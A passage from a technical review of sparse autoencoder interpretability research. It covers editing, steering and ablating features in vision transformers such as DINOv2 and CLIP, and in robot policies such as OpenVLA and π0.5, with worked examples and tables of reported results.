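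| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy on flowers rose by almost 32 points while the most active features stayed almost the same. EuroSAT was the main exception, perhaps because satellite images differ greatly from ordinary photographs. Even there, a "gained" feature is one already in the dictionary that became highly active for a class, and the term does not imply that the model created a new direction.

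Lim and colleagues also kept the same small set of features in both models and found that the adapted model classified images more accurately. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from assigning existing features to the right classes. On classes left out of the adaptation, accuracy fell slightly for flowers, from 69.3% to 68.4%, and more for EuroSAT, from 62.4% to 55.8%. This fits their explanation, because a general improvement in CLIP's features would probably have helped those classes too.

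The method can't easily detect new features because the dictionary comes from the original CLIP. A feature that appeared only after adaptation would mostly end up in the reconstruction error. As a partial check, Lim and colleagues trained another autoencoder on a MaPLe model and got consistent results in the masking tests. Retraining all of CLIP's weights could still create features that MaPLe's few added tokens cannot.

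Training a linear head on a frozen DINOv2 cannot change the model's features. The head only learns new ways to use them, so engineers need to ask whether training changed the features or just their use only when they also train part of the vision model.

### Ranking features before editing them

Testing tens of thousands of features individually is slow, so Gu and colleagues first rank them by activation times sensitivity. They apply this to DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, an image model that learns from captions. The aim is to find which features of the patch tokens support a chosen feature of the class token. For patch p, let g_p be the slope of the class-token feature with respect to the patch's activation. The sensitivity to patch feature k is the dot product of g_p and w_k, and the feature's rank depends on

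σ_k = Σ_p |z_{p,k}(g_p · w_k)|.

A feature with strength 5 and sensitivity 0.1 on one patch scores 0.5, while one with strength 1 and sensitivity 2 scores 2. The score is gradient times input, but because it is calculated through the model's last block instead of a linear head, it only approximates the effect of an edit. The absolute values prevent a positive effect on one patch from cancelling a negative effect on another.

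Gu and colleagues then combine the directions of the top features, weighted by their sensitivities, and move the patch tokens along the combined direction. They turn the edited tokens back into an image with a separately trained decoder, feed that image to DINOv3, and measure the target feature and the other class-token features. Because the decoder is imperfect, they compare the results with those from an unedited image that has also gone through it.

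They tested 128 class-token features on five bird photographs each. As a baseline, they moved the same patches directly along the slope g_p, without a dictionary. The baseline worked only for small edits. Beyond about 1% of the combined length of all patch tokens, the images collapsed and the target feature stopped rising. With the combination of dictionary features, the target rose fairly steadily up to about 20%. When the combination included more than 32 patch features, it also changed the target more, relative to other class-token features, than the baseline did.

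In one example, the top-ranked patch feature was an Elsewhere feature, which is active on the background when the object is present. Editing it changed the image considerably but also affected many class-token features besides the target. This agrees with Fel and colleagues' finding that such features have high weight in DINOv2's classifier. However, the target was a class-token feature rather than the output of a task head.

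Individually edited patch features moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time after being decoded into an image and encoded again, compared with 87.0% for class-token features edited through a group of patch features. The image decoder may cause some of these failures, but they are still a good reason to measure the edited feature again before interpreting the output.

Edits can also improve the names given to features. Gu and colleagues asked a language model to predict which of two bird photographs would activate a DINOv3 feature more. Its accuracy was 73.0% when it saw examples of strong and weak activation, and 74.8% when it also saw images reconstructed after edits. Adding the edited images helped in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. One feature seemed to concern pale tails, or perhaps birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased it, the tail became whiter.

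### Editing the patches of one object

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2, CLIP and I-JEPA, a self-supervised model that learns by predicting its own representations of hidden image regions. They trained a linear layer to connect each model to the language model Gemma-2-2B, so that Gemma could describe images. During training, they penalised image tokens that a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma's text activations could not reconstruct. They could then edit each image token along a direction with a known meaning in text, such as "cat" or "dog".

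They edited only the patches inside an object's bounding box in each of 100 photographs, then used another language model to judge the new description. A failed edit scored 0, a successful edit that introduced invented details scored 1, and a successful edit without them scored 2. The first column below shows how often the token that most activated a concept lay on the corresponding object.

| Vision model | Token on the right object | Removal | Replacement | Removal without extra training | Replacement without extra training |
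|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| I-JEPA | 70.2% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

DINOv2 did best by a wide margin, probably because its tokens keep information about an object in the patches where the object appears. In CLIP, the token that most activates "cat" is often on the background, so editing the cat's patches can leave information about the cat in place.

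The ranking depends on the extra training as well as the vision model. Without that training, DINOv2 had the lowest scores of the three. The location of the edit also affects the scores. When Kravets and colleagues used PatchSAE's features to edit patches inside CLIP, the scores were 0.65 for removal and 0.99 for replacement, much better than for editing CLIP's tokens inside Gemma. The main experiment uses directions from a text dictionary, so it does not identify which of DINOv2's own features Gemma relies on.

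### When removing a feature changes nothing

If editing a feature has no effect, the model may still use it, because something else can compensate for its loss. On the animal segmenter's edge token, for example, fur and outline compensate for each other.

Information about sand can also survive in the reconstruction error, because adding only the difference removes just the part of "sand" that the dictionary represents and deliberately preserves the rest. The head may then still recognise a beach. Repeating the edit on the reconstruction alone, with the unedited reconstruction as the control, can help to detect this.

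Normalisation can hide the effect of removing a feature even when no other feature carries the same information. Vision transformers rescale their activations between steps, and a simplified version of this sets each token's length to 1. Suppose a token contains two perpendicular features with strengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5 and the normalised strengths are 0.6 and 0.8. A head with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives a score of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If we remove the second feature, which supplied 40% of that score, normalisation raises the first from 0.6 to 1, and the score is still 1.

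Compensation seems likely in real models too. In DINOv2, the study of the residual replacement model removed the selected features in one layer and measured those selected in later layers. The later features lost 54.8% of their strength on average, compared with 33.9% after random removals. The remaining 45.2% must have come from other features, reconstruction error or inputs that the edit did not reach.

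Researchers can look for compensation by removing features in groups and checking whether the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Testing every pair is usually impractical, since a token with 149 active features has about 11,000 pairs. Features that often occur together are a sensible place to start. It also helps to record the raw score as well as the label, and to re-encode the activations at a later layer to see whether other features have become stronger.

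### When the edited activation never occurs naturally

A change in the output can also be misleading. A segmentation head labels every token it receives, including one that no photograph could produce. If an edit creates such a token, the label may change because the token is unnatural rather than because the edit removed a particular feature.

Removing a sparse feature is safer in this respect than setting a neuron to zero. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so zero is a normal strength for them. Zero would be highly unusual for some others, such as the three position features that Fel and colleagues found active across their whole dataset. Large increases are riskier, as the collapsed images in Gu and colleagues' baseline show.

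Even when each feature's strength is normal, the combination of features may be unnatural. Suppose we remove an Elsewhere feature from the background of a rabbit photograph but leave the features for fur and ears. If DINOv2 always activates the Elsewhere feature when a rabbit is present, no real photograph produces this combination. A fall in the rabbit score would show that the classifier responds to the feature, but not that it needs the feature to recognise rabbits in real photographs. When two features always occur together, any edit that separates them creates an unnatural activation, so this problem has no complete solution.

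Kravets and colleagues' removals have a related problem. After they removed a cat from a picture of a couch, Gemma described a person on the couch with a white shirt and a red scarf. The description no longer mentioned the cat, so the removal succeeded by that measure, but the edited patches did not represent an empty couch. For DINOv2, 49 of the 100 removals led to invented details like these. Replacing one object with another led to them in only 28 cases, perhaps because the edited patches then had coherent content for Gemma to describe.

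Several checks make a positive result more credible. Experimenters can keep each feature within the range of strengths found in real images and compare the edited tokens with their nearest real neighbours. They can also try several strengths, since an effect that begins with small edits is less likely to come from damage than one that appears only at extreme values. A good test of the sand feature would be to replace its strengths in the beach photograph with those from a photograph of bare soil. If the label still changed from "sand" to "earth", while equally large changes to other active features did not change it, unnatural activations would be a much less likely explanation.

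## How many features have an effect, and how many are enough

Most editing experiments test features chosen in advance, such as sand or yellow feathers. To find out what share of a whole dictionary affects the output, researchers have to make the same edit to thousands of features and count how many pass a fixed threshold. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, which is not strictly self-supervised.

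### Counting steerable features in CLIP

They used a Base-size CLIP with 32-pixel patches and a dictionary of 49,152 features for layer 11, the last of its 12 layers (numbered from 0). CLIP can compare an image with any text, so they treated its output as probabilities over 5,000 words. For each feature, they set its strength to 150 in every patch and recomputed the probabilities. Strengths above 150 had no further effect.

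The steerability of feature f is the average squared change in these probabilities:

S_f = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ (P̃ᵢᵥ − Pᵢᵥ)².

Here N is the number of images, and Pᵢᵥ and P̃ᵢᵥ are the probabilities of word v for image i before and after the edit. (The printed formula leaves out the sum over words, but the paper's explanation implies it.) Suppose every word starts with a probability near zero. If the edit moves all the probability to one word, the score is about 1. If it splits the probability equally between two words, the score is 2 × 0.5², or 0.5, and for ten words it is 0.1. A threshold of 0.10 therefore selects features that concentrate the probability on fewer than about ten words.

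Because the change is squared, the score also counts drops in probability. If CLIP had given "dog" a probability of 0.8 and the edit spread that probability thinly over thousands of other words, the score would be about 0.64, even though the feature had not steered the output towards any particular word. This matters only where CLIP was confident before the edit.

Of 12,000 sampled features, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, meaning they moved all the probability to a single word, in one case "dragon". Another steerable feature spread its effect over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". If the sample is representative, the full dictionary contains about 5,400 steerable features. Joseph and colleagues report that 10–15% of features are typically steerable in the deeper layers.

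These figures measure the effect of forcing a feature to a high strength everywhere. In an ordinary photograph, the same feature may be weak or active on only two patches, and removing it may change nothing. The 11% is therefore not an estimate of the share of features CLIP relies on.

### Better features or just more of them

Joseph and colleagues also steered individual neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the units at layer 11, features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, or 11%, and neurons to about 50, or 1%. (The two figures of 11% have no connection. One is a share of features and the other a share of words.)

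A quarter of the dictionary is about 12,000 features, but a quarter of the neurons is only 192. The neurons reached one word for every four units, and the features one for every 22. According to the paper, the proportion of steerable units is similar for both. The dictionary does better in this test because it has 64 times as many units. That is useful for steering the model, but it doesn't show that a typical feature has more influence than a typical neuron.

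A layer with many steerable features is also not necessarily the best one to edit for a given task. In one test, CLIP had to classify the gender of people in photographs while hair colour acted as a misleading cue. Joseph and colleagues first chose features to maximise both overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst-performing group. Removing features for blond hair then raised the worst group's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1% at layers 7 and 8, the best layers. In another test, CLIP had to tell waterbirds from landbirds on misleading backgrounds. The best layer was 2, where the worst group's accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, and edits at layer 11 made no difference. When the researchers allowed the other groups to lose up to four points of accuracy, the best layer became 9 in the gender test, where the worst group reached 86.7%, and 5 in the bird test, where it reached 36.6%. The accuracies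 in the gender test move in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 photographs. The two improvements in that test therefore amount to 6 and 16 photographs, and each is the best result from several layers and dictionaries.

Removing features had a larger effect in a third test. CLIP often misclassifies an object when somebody writes the name of a different object across the picture. Joseph and colleagues looked for features that were stronger on photographs with such writing than on the same photographs without it. They also included features with directions similar to these, which gave 495 features in total, about 1% of the dictionary. Removing them raised accuracy on three sets of these pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by only 0.7 points.

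### Features that never fire

Many dictionaries contain dead features, which never fire on any image in the test set. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) trained dictionaries of 24,576 features each on only the class token of DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. In the dictionary for the original model, 86% of the features were dead. For five finetuned versions, four of which also had some weights pruned, the share ranged from 68% to 76%.

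When Zhang trained a dictionary for the original model on all tokens instead, only 37% of its features were dead. An image has one class token and many patch tokens, so the class token probably varies too little to keep thousands of features in use. The 14% of features that did fire in the class-token dictionary still reproduced over 99% of the class token's variance.

The layer makes an even bigger difference. After block 3 of DeiT-III (counting from 0), only about 17 class-token features (0.07%) ever fired, and an average of 16 active features reproduced the token almost perfectly. At that depth, the class token differs little from one image to the next. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly little activity in the class token of DINOv2's early layers.

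Any calculation of the share of a dictionary that a task uses must exclude dead features. Removing a feature that is always zero cannot change anything, so it would count as irrelevant to every task. For example, 500 features that matter to a task make up 2% of a dictionary of 24,576, but if 86% of that dictionary is dead, they make up over 14% of the features that ever fire. The lower figure reflects how the dictionary was trained more than it reflects the task. A feature that is dead on ImageNet may fire on satellite images, so the calculation must also specify the dataset.

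Steering needs more care, because setting a dead feature's strength to 150 activates it. Its direction may well then push the output towards some word, even though no photograph in the dataset would activate the feature. Joseph and colleagues added a training term that discourages dead features, but some of the 12,000 features in their sample may still have been dead, and these could have fallen above or below the threshold.

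### Limits set by the dictionary

Even live features are mostly inactive on any one image. In the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues, each token has 8 active features on average and an image has 261 tokens, which gives 2,088 activations per image. Even if each activation belonged to a different feature, only 6.5% of the 32,000 features would be active, and the actual share is lower because many features repeat across patches. So if an experimenter removes features one at a time from a single image, at least 93% of the removals will have no effect. This follows from the sparsity alone, so it holds for segmentation, depth estimation and any other task.

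The CLIP dictionaries have a very different limit. Joseph and colleagues found between 300 and 700 active features per patch token, and their CLIP has 49 patches. By the same calculation, up to 30–70% of the dictionary could be active on one image. If 5% of features mattered in DINOv2 and 20% in CLIP, the difference could therefore come entirely from the sparsity each group of researchers chose.

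The share of features that have an effect also grows with the number of images. The average DINOv2 feature fires on one token in 4,000, so it appears in at most about one image in 15. A feature with no effect on the first photograph may be important on the fiftieth. If 400 features affect the segmentation of one photograph on which 2,000 are active, they make up 1.25% of the dictionary and 20% of the active features. Both percentages are correct, and a report should also give the number of features, 400.

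Giving only the number of features doesn't solve the problem either, because a larger dictionary might split "sand" into "wet sand" and "dry sand", which would increase the number of relevant features without any change in the model. Comparisons between tasks are safer when they use one dictionary, because the shares then have the same denominator. Fel and colleagues used one dictionary for the shares they plotted for classification, segmentation and depth estimation.

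### Retraining on part of the activations

Testing how many features are enough requires a different experiment. Researchers discard part of the activations, train a new head on the rest and measure how much accuracy drops.

Early work of this kind used neurons. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, 2021) trained heads with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that the heads could remain accurate. Nanda and colleagues (*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, 2023) chose neurons at random. They report that, for classifying small photographs into ten classes, a new head on a random 20% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 came within 5% of the accuracy of a head on the full layer.

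A feature's direction usually has a component on many neurons, so a random fifth of the neurons can keep a weakened version of every feature, even if the model has no duplicates. In the toy example, the fur direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so a head that receives only the second neuron can still detect fur. Being able to discard 80% of the neurons therefore doesn't show that 80% of the information in the layer is surplus. Discarding 80% of the features in a dictionary is a much harsher test.

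Zhang trained small heads on selected neurons in a finetuned DeiT-III and measured their AUROC, the probability that a head scores a random image of the right class higher than a random image of another class. Guessing gives 0.5. In blocks 1 to 6, the best neuron for each class reached 0.78 on average, and the best eight reached 0.88. Each block has 3,072 neurons of this kind, so eight is about a quarter of one per cent. However, each head had to recognise only one class, and a different class could need a different eight.

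Olson and colleagues trained two linear heads on ImageNet, one on the class token from DINOv2's last layer and the other on that token's strengths in a dictionary of 12,288 features. They then tested both heads on other sets of images with the same classes.

| Test images | Head on original activations | Head on feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% |
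| Pencil sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2% | 66.3% |

On the first four sets, the feature strengths did slightly better than the activations. These small gains may not mean much, since Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the original head. The nine-point loss on paintings, cartoons and sculptures is harder to dismiss. The dictionary was trained only on ImageNet photographs, so it may fail to reproduce something in the activations that is needed for artistic images, although this wouldn't explain why the features did well on pencil sketches. Features that are enough for one collection of images can still be inadequate for another.

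The experiment doesn't measure how many of the 12,288 features a head needs, because the head received all of them. One could find the number by training separate heads on the 10, 100 and 1,000 highest-ranked features, and on equally active random sets of the same sizes, then plotting the results.

The kind of head can also change the answer. Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2025), in *Which Direction to Choose?*, tested class tokens from MAE, a self-supervised model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Linear heads scored about 50% on a balanced test, little better than guessing. But a classifier that used the angle between an image's key vector and the average key vector of 500 examples reached 81%. Normalising vectors taken partway through the last block of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, raised a linear head's accuracy from 71% to 94%. So a head may do badly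 on a small set of features because it can't use them.

### Why a few can be enough when none is necessary

Suppose 20 features carry the same evidence that a patch shows an animal. Each has strength 1 on animal patches and 0 elsewhere. The existing head gives each a weight of 1 and labels a patch "animal" when the total exceeds 10.

Removing any one feature leaves a score of 19, so no single feature is necessary. Any 11 features are enough for this head. If we keep only four, the score is 4 and the head fails, but a new head trained on those four can lower the threshold to 2 and be right every time. A new head can also do this with just one feature, so the number of features that is enough is 11 without retraining and 1 with it. Experiments that retrain the head tend to give the smaller number.

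The same example explains why random subsets can do so well. If the 20 features belong to a dictionary of 1,000 and we keep 200 at random, the chance of losing all 20 is about 0.8²⁰, or 1%. If only one feature carried the evidence, the chance of losing it would be 80%. The success of random subsets therefore suggests that the model duplicates its evidence across many features.

Duplicates can still be useful because real feature strengths are noisy. If the errors are independent, averaging 20 features reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5, while averaging four reduces it by a factor of only 2. The extra reduction might matter on a patch of fur in deep shade, but not on an easy patch.

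Real models contain several kinds of overlapping evidence. Olson and colleagues found DINOv2 features that respond to whole groups of ImageNet classes, including whales and woodwind instruments. A photograph of a killer whale could activate one feature for whales in general and another for that species, and either would often be enough for a head. Kaltampanidis and colleagues trained heads to segment images from DINO's keys and, separately, from its values, the vectors that self-attention mixes together. Accuracy was 72.1% with the keys and 72.0% with the values. Some overlap is unsurprising because a model computes both from the same tokens, but a segmenter with access to both could therefore do without either one with little loss of accuracy.

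Zhang measured sufficiency without retraining the model or its head. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, an optimisation procedure searched DeiT-III for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decision on whether an image belonged to the class. The model has 74,160 nodes, each of which is either one attention head's query, key or value, or one number in a vector elsewhere in a block. The procedure replaced all nodes outside this set with their average values and prevented normalisation from amplifying the ones that remained.

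The resulting sets, called circuits, contained 15% of the nodes on average. Before a final step that trimmed them slightly, they agreed with the model on about 90% of images in a set where half showed the class in question. Random sets of the same size agreed on at most 68%. Smaller circuits can do as well, since in the 18 classes where a comparison was possible, a search with a stronger size penalty reached the same fidelity with about seven percentage points fewer nodes.

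Each circuit also serves only one class, and a node that one class can do without may be part of another's circuit. Only 2.7% of the nodes appeared in at least 90 of the 100 circuits, so the full model needs many more nodes than any one decision does. Replacing a random 10% of the nodes with their averages lowered DeiT-III's accuracy over all 1,000 classes by about a quarter.

A further test suggests that a class's circuit matters more for recognizing that class than other parts of the model do. Zhang deleted 70% of DeiT-III's weights, which lowered its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits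 or from random nodes undid at most 42%. DeiT-III was trained with labels, so these percentages may not hold for DINOv2.

### What the other 89% may be doing

In the CLIP experiment, 89% of the sampled features scored below the threshold. Joseph and colleagues suggest several reasons besides irrelevance why a feature might score low. The 5,000-word vocabulary may lack the right word for it. One feature was associated with "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", which suggests a coherent meaning that no single word in the vocabulary captured. Other features may work only in combination, and a strength of 150 may push the activations so far from normal that later steps no longer work properly.

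A feature can also affect the output by providing information that later layers use, rather than by directly making the concept it is named after more likely to appear. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished these two roles in the language model Gemma-2. They gave each feature an input score and an output score. The input score is high if the words that activate the feature match the words associated with its direction. The output score is high if strengthening the feature makes those associated words more likely to come next. They tested 100 features per layer, and few had high scores for both. Output scores were close to zero in the first half of the model and rose in the last third, where input scores fell.

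One early feature was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it greatly, Gemma-2 mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The edit changed the output, but mainly towards a word that the score does not count. Similarly, a vision feature for wet texture might help later layers recognise a beach but score poorly in a test of whether it moves CLIP's output towards "wet".

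## Which features drive robot policies

A robot policy turns camera images into movements, and each movement changes what the camera records next. Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on these policies and altered the resulting features while the robot was working. The evidence on control comes from these experiments, because Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 study had no robot task. Most of the experiments examine features from layers after the image encoder, and training on robot data has changed those features.

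### How DINOv2's features reach the robot

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It passes each image through two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and a small network converts their patch features into tokens for the language model Llama-2. Llama-2 processes these tokens and the instruction through 32 layers and outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The original OpenVLA rounds each number to one of 256 values, while a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous values.

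Researchers who study OpenVLA usually train their dictionaries on its Llama-2 layers. A feature in these layers may combine information from DINOv2, SigLIP and the instruction, so showing that the policy uses the feature does not reveal which DINOv2 features the policy depends on.

Much of the other evidence comes from the VLA π0.5. Its vision-language part, PaliGemma, encodes images with SigLIP, which is not strictly self-supervised. A separate 18-layer network, the action expert, uses information from PaliGemma to produce 50 future actions at a time, with one token for each. Results on π0.5 are useful for judging the methods but provide little evidence about DINOv2.

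Some small policies use DINOv2 as their only image encoder. Their designers have tested them mainly by changing the architecture and retraining, not by editing features.

### Why rollouts are the test

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on a physical robot. Small errors accumulate during a rollout. Running the policy on recorded images and comparing its movements with the recorded ones takes much less work, but it doesn't capture this accumulation. If a policy had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each of 200 steps, it would complete about 13% of its attempts (0.99²⁰⁰), compared with about 82% if the chance were 0.1%.

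In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, kept every feature, and ran the policy on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks. The table shows the results for OpenVLA, which succeeded in 68.0% of rollouts without the replacement.

| Llama-2 layer | Variance reproduced | Successful rollouts |
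|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 34.8% |

A reconstruction that misses 0.1% of the variance can evidently stop the policy from working. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's rounding, since a small error can move a number to a different step, and later layers and movements can amplify the error. In failed rollouts, the policy typically ended up outputting almost no movement. The camera image then stayed the same, so the robot remained stalled. In the same test, π0.5, which outputs continuous values, kept success above 95% at every layer they tried, although some reconstructions missed about 4% of the variance.

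Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five VLAs and a small policy without language in over 420,000 rollouts. They found a different kind of failure in π0.5, whose policy could fail when run on autoencoder reconstructions even though the autoencoders reproduced over 95% of the variance. For the action expert, they trained some autoencoders on each of the 50 action tokens separately and others on the average of the 50. The unmodified policy succeeded in 89.9% of rollouts, compared with 81.3% with the separate reconstructions and 3.3% with the averaged ones.

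Averaging removes the order of the movements. Suppose a "close the gripper" feature has strength 0 on the first 40 tokens and 1 on the last 10. Its average is 0.2, and writing 0.2 into all 50 tokens erases the information about when the gripper should close. The 95% figure may not reflect this loss, because an autoencoder trained on averages only has to reproduce the average.

Averaging was similarly harmful in OpenVLA-OFT, where success was 80.1% with separate reconstructions and 7.3% with averaged ones. It made little difference in two other VLAs, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, and it improved success in a third, X-VLA, from 50.6% to 80.4%. In a comparison at one layer, OpenVLA-OFT's success with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% when Grant and colleagues added the autoencoder's output as a change to the original activations instead of replacing them. They report no such test for π0.5, so the fall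 to 3.3% has been shown only for replacement.

Since the size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) weights the error by its effect on the action. Let e be the error on a token and g the slope of the action's log-probability with respect to that token's activation. A small error changes the log-probability by about e·g. Averaging the square over many examples gives

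e F eᵀ, where F is the average of gᵀg.

The animal segmenter's shaded token had an error of (0, 0, 0.1). This error would have no effect on the action if the slope of the log-probability were (5, 0, 0), but would change the log-probability by 0.5 if the slope were (0, 0, 5). In tests on the VLA MolmoAct2, dictionaries trained with this weighting reproduced less of the variance but better preserved the probabilities of recorded actions.

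### Features that match a concept and features that move the arm

One way to choose features for a robot experiment is to look for those that match a concept, such as "bowl". Grant and colleagues score each feature by

d × frequency,

where d is the feature's average strength in tasks with the concept minus its average in the other tasks, divided by the standard deviation. Frequency is the share of samples in which the feature is active. If a feature averages 3 in tasks with a bowl and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 1. If it is active in half the samples, its score is 0.5.

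Another way to select features is to choose those that correlate best with the arm's movements. Grant and colleagues compared this with selection by concept in π0.5's action expert on LIBERO's object tasks, where the robot has to pick up various objects. Removing the features selected by concept left success at 93%, while removing those selected by correlation lowered it by 14 points.

On another set of ten LIBERO tasks, the top concept feature for "open" alone separated the tasks that involve opening something from those that do not, without error. The policy may still succeed without such a feature, perhaps because other features carry the same information. The comparison that found the 14-point drop also lacks a necessary control, which is to remove random features that are equally active.

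Across the five VLAs, Grant and colleagues removed one concept feature at a time, testing about 15,000 combinations of concept and task. The share of removals with no effect on success ranged from 28% in SmolVLA to 92% in OpenVLA-OFT, with π0.5 at 54%. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more, so an average over features would hide how much their effects differ.

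The instruction is also easy to decode but matters only in some scenes. In the late layers of all five VLAs, a linear classifier could identify the kind of instruction the policy had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts. When they left the instruction empty, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100% to 96% on the object tasks, but from 98% to 12% on tasks where one scene allows several goals.

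Grant and colleagues also trained linear probes, one for each of seven action dimensions, to predict the movement from π0.5's activations. The probes reached an R² of 97–98%, so they explained nearly all of the variation in the movements. Projecting out the probes' directions necessarily brought R² to about zero, and they report that rollouts then failed. They do not give a success rate or compare this with removing random directions, as amnesic probing does. Still, with seven probes they would have removed only about seven of the expert's 1,024 directions, far fewer than the hundreds that Elazar and colleagues removed from BERT. The failures are plausible evidence that π0.5 uses these directions, though that would be expected so close to the output.

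Grant and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of the goal in PaliGemma. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction at the instruction's token positions in layer 2. This direction was the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler.

| Condition in π0.5 | Successful rollouts (of 150) |
|---|---|
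| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler only | 12 |
| Filler plus the goal direction | 113 |
| Filler plus a random direction of equal length | 6 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 |

At layer 5, the goal direction gave 74 successes, and a version built from only 32 dictionary features gave 64, so a few dozen features can supply most of that direction's effect. A related edit in OpenVLA-OFT had almost no effect, with 8 successes in 30 attempts compared with 6 for the filler alone. In that policy, image and instruction tokens share all of Llama-2's layers, which may leave no separate place to edit the goal.

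### Choosing features by what happens in the rollout

Jin and colleagues select features without naming a concept first. Their method approximates the path of the robot's hand with straight lines between selected moments, using as few moments as possible while staying close to the real path. These moments tend to fall at turning points such as reaching, grasping and releasing. It then groups moments across rollouts by similarity in camera image, robot state and elapsed time, and keeps the groups that occur in at least half of a task's rollouts.

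Each feature gets a score for how sharply its strength changes around these events. The method takes the five timesteps on either side of an event, subtracts the feature's average over that window, and compares the result with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. A feature with a constant strength of 10 scores zero, while one that jumps from 0 to 2 as the gripper closes gets a positive score.

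Jin and colleagues removed the top features one at a time and averaged the results, using five features per set of tasks for OpenVLA and three for π0.5. They compared event features with the features most active near events, the features most active overall, and random features that fire at least sometimes.

| Edited layer | No edit | Event features | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
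|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Llama-2 layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The OpenVLA result is the most informative. Removing event features did more than four times as much damage as removing the most active features, so the size of the edit probably doesn't explain the difference. The two rankings shared only 5% of their features. In the action expert, removing almost any highly active feature ruined the policy, and the event score added nothing. Random features are less active, so these figures alone don't show whether the damage came from the importance of the selected features or from the size of the edit.

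PaliGemma seems to store much of its information redundantly. Removing a single feature had little effect at any layer Jin and colleagues tested, but removing 16 random active features together at layer 0 lowered success on the goal tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%. The same kind of removal at layer 16 had almost no effect. The action expert reads from PaliGemma at every depth, so a late edit affects fewer of the layers it reads from.

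The features that mattered in one task also mattered in another. When Jin and colleagues chose features using one task and removed them during another, success fell by nearly as much as when they used the same task for both. These features may be involved in general steps such as moving and grasping.

Success rates can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, but the robot still completed all 30 attempts. The feature came from the random sample, so the ranking had not identified it. Jin and colleagues chose it after screening several features, so new rollouts would give a fairer estimate of its effect.

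Similar edits were tested on a physical arm running π0.5, which had to approach either red or yellow poker chips. Suppressing selected features in layer 17 of the action expert left the arm further from the requested colour, and stronger suppression had a larger effect. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The edits were kept small for safety, because strong ones had made the simulated arm unstable.

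### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues patched activations over whole rollouts. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then copied them into the policy while it attempted a second task in a different scene. At every step, they overwrote all 50 action tokens in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the movements resembled those of the first task more than those of the second. The policy succeeded at the second task in only 2.6%.

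In a control experiment, the edit was repeated with random directions of the same length to show that the effect was not just due to a large disturbance. The movements then resembled the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about the rate expected by chance. On a physical arm, patching produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never performed the recorded task without patching, and did so once in 48 attempts with random directions.

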